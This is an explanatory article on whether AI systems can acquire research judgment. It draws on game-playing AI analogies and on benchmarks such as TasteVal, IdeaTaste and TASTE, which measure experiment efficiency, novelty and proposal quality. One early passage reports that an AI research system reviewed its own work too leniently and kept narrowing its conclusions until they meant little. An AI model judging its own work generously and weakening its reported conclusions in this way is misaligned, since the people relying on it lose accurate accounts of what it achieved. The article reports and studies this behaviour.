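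Kapoor's group proposed a stricter test called shadow evaluation. They took the research questions from two new papers, gave an AI system six days and $3,000 of computing for each, and asked the original authors to grade the results. The system was based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and included software that simulated peer review. It ran hundreds of experiments and wrote plausible literature reviews, but the authors scored one project 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The system reviewed its own work too leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little. Two projects with one system are a small sample. Some experts also told Nature that tighter controls on the system would solve part of the problem.

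TasteVal is a more controlled test of what happens when a good early reward is missing. It has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model. The model being tested designs the experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the model with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model gets a compute multiplier of 2.

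Normally, the model sees a score after each experiment, computed on data similar to the final test. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also created versions that hid these scores and how they were calculated. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Multiplier with scores visible | Multiplier with scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 (0.64–1.85) | 0.54 (0.23–1.34) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06–0.28) | 0.057 (0.021–0.16) |

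Both multipliers fell by at least half, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. No expert tried the versions with hidden scores, so human performance might have fallen just as much.

The models responded by making their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets chosen to resemble the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on those tests often predicted the final result poorly. Designing a good intermediate reward is therefore part of the research, whereas OpenAI's Dota 2 team did it once, before training began.

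### The literature as a collection of replays

AlphaStar needed human games because random play almost never finds a winning plan in StarCraft II. Random experiments would almost never lead to a discovery either. Scientific papers are an obvious substitute for the human games, and a language model trained on them starts far ahead of a program without that training.

But a replay contains every action, including the mistakes, while a paper usually presents a finished result and leaves out most of the failed attempts. In this respect papers are closer to the strategy summaries in AlphaStar's training, which listed what a player had built but not how. A model can learn more from papers about which methods worked than about when to give up on one that isn't working. The system in the shadow evaluation committed to hypotheses early and didn't go back when its methods failed. AlphaStar's designers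 countered a similar tendency with restarts and rewards for following varied human strategies.

Models already combine published ideas well. Jaffe and Sherburn used Fable 5.0 to sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined known parts, "modified" ones changed the structure of at least one part, and "invented" ones contained a part that didn't exist in the literature. Composed submissions were the most common kind in the more successful runs. None of the 540 submissions was invented, and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs contained no inventions either.

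The human experts invented nothing either: 20% of their submissions were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The models' lack of inventions therefore may not mean that they can't get beyond what they have read. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for an invention, or the tasks may not need one.

Epoch directly tested whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could invent a training method. Its benchmark for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-devised method in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper, and Epoch cut off their internet access. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Most of Sol's improvement seems to have come from older techniques that it already had.

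Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Fable 5.1 matched the paper's result, although both had probably seen the paper in training. Astra did best, with a partial version of the published method. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is having them. These results concern a single paper, so they don't show how often models would fail to rediscover a human innovation.

### What other researchers will build on

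A theorem's value depends partly on whether other people use it, though its truth does not. Similarly, an order to support an attack in Diplomacy is useless unless the other player attacks. A program that did research only with copies of itself could develop questions and notation that nobody else wanted, just as DORA developed conventions that its partners didn't share.

Learning the human conventions is one remedy, and *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models know them. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but matched its concrete approaches far less well. The test resembles checking how well a Diplomacy program predicts human orders. It doesn't measure quality,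 since an excellent idea that no one pursued in 2026 would score badly.

Other tests ask experts for their preferences. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers rate proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% at first, but rose to 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs and the analysis kept only strongly held judgments. Keeping only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores left 92 comparisons, with estimated agreement of 77%. The best model, Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few comparisons.

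The filtering removes cases on which experts disagree, which makes the test more reliable but less typical. If many research decisions are like those cases, there may often be no shared judgment for a model to learn.

Hall and Myers found the same problem in political science. They had 19 models propose studies of American politics, then asked doctoral students and AI graders to compare the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder. The graders didn't know which were which. GPT-4's study designs beat Snyder's 9% of the time. Almost all the leading models released in 2026 did better than Snyder on design, but the graders still mostly preferred his questions.

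Questions from highly cited papers are a demanding comparison, since they are the most successful questions of a long career. The human graders also did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that a question may be partly a "relational good", valued because a person asked it, but the grading was blind, so this can't easily explain why the models lost.

Diplodocus's penalty for departing from human play suggests a compromise between copying people and ignoring them. Suppose researchers pursue an unusual idea in one project out of 1,000, and a program estimates that it is worth 0.05 more than the conventional choice. Under the piKL formula used in Diplomacy, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, the program would pick the unusual idea 0.2% of the time with λ = 0.1, 13% with λ = 0.01 and 96% with λ = 0.005. A strong penalty would therefore produce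 research that people would have done anyway. A weak penalty is useful only if the program's estimate of 0.05 is right, and in Diplomacy such estimates came from a value network trained on huge numbers of self-play games.

Acceptance by other people also takes time. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities will.

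### The price of an attempt

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself. An attempt at a TasteVal task with Claude Opus 5.5 costs an average of $282, so 44 million attempts would cost about $12 billion. TasteVal's tasks are small, and Jaffe and Sherburn designed them to be quick to score. Epoch's project allowed 3,000 GPU-hours per attempt, more than four times what it took to train the superhuman Generals.io program.

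Money can't always buy more attempts, either. More funding won't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years. Jaffe and Sherburn argue that in computing, running ten experiments at once is not the same as running them in sequence, because only in sequence can a researcher learn from each before designing the next.

Formal proofs are much closer to games, because checking one takes little time and no laboratory. Short training runs on small models fall in between. Even in mathematics, though, a program that sets its own problems needs a way to tell which are worth solving, as Brown's example of 30-digit multiplication showed.

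A shortage of attempts matters less if a program can learn more from each one. People become good researchers after a few dozen projects, so research judgment can't inherently require millions of examples. None of the game-playing programs learned that efficiently from scratch, but a language model starts with what it learned in pretraining.

More thought before each experiment might also help, as search does in games. Jaffe and Sherburn kept Opus 5.0 working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. It often predicted results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high and it cost 53% more, but the 95% interval for the increase runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the benefit is uncertain.

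### Is research judgment a prediction problem?

When researchers decide which experiment to run, they make predictions much as AlphaZero's value network does. With enough feedback, a program could perhaps learn to make these predictions better than people do.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability separately by having models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results from the same projects. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608 on the scale they used. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211 because of random variation. The models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and their error has been falling by about 0.05 a year.

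In *TasteVal*'s main results, Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it used experiments more efficiently than the best expert attempts. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) applies the idea to individual decisions. It shows a model two possible next steps in a real project and counts the one that led to the better outcome as correct, which is close to how a value network learns.

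Even on these tasks, the quality of the models' final results, regardless of speed, has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. *TasteVal* supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can pick one worth solving. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues more generally that tests of AI research have mostly covered narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

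DORA's record supports this objection in one respect, because more self-play would not have taught it how people play. Feedback on research could fail in the same way if it measured the wrong thing.

Much therefore depends on whether judgment learned on checkable tasks carries over to the rest. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its developers doubted that training on a single hard-to-verify benchmark would carry over very well, reasoning that if it did, models would already be much stronger in general. The hidden-score versions of *TasteVal* don't settle this. With the score hidden, Opus 5.0 lost about as large a share of its multiplier as the much weaker Opus 4.5, so it depended on a visible score about as much, but it was still about nine times as efficient as Opus 4.5.

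The political science results give the best evidence that some judgment carries over. No automatic grader exists for a study of American politics, yet models went from designing them badly to designing them better than a leading expert did in published work. They have improved much less at choosing questions. More training might fix that too, but where experts disagree about what makes a question good, their ratings can't give a program a clear target.
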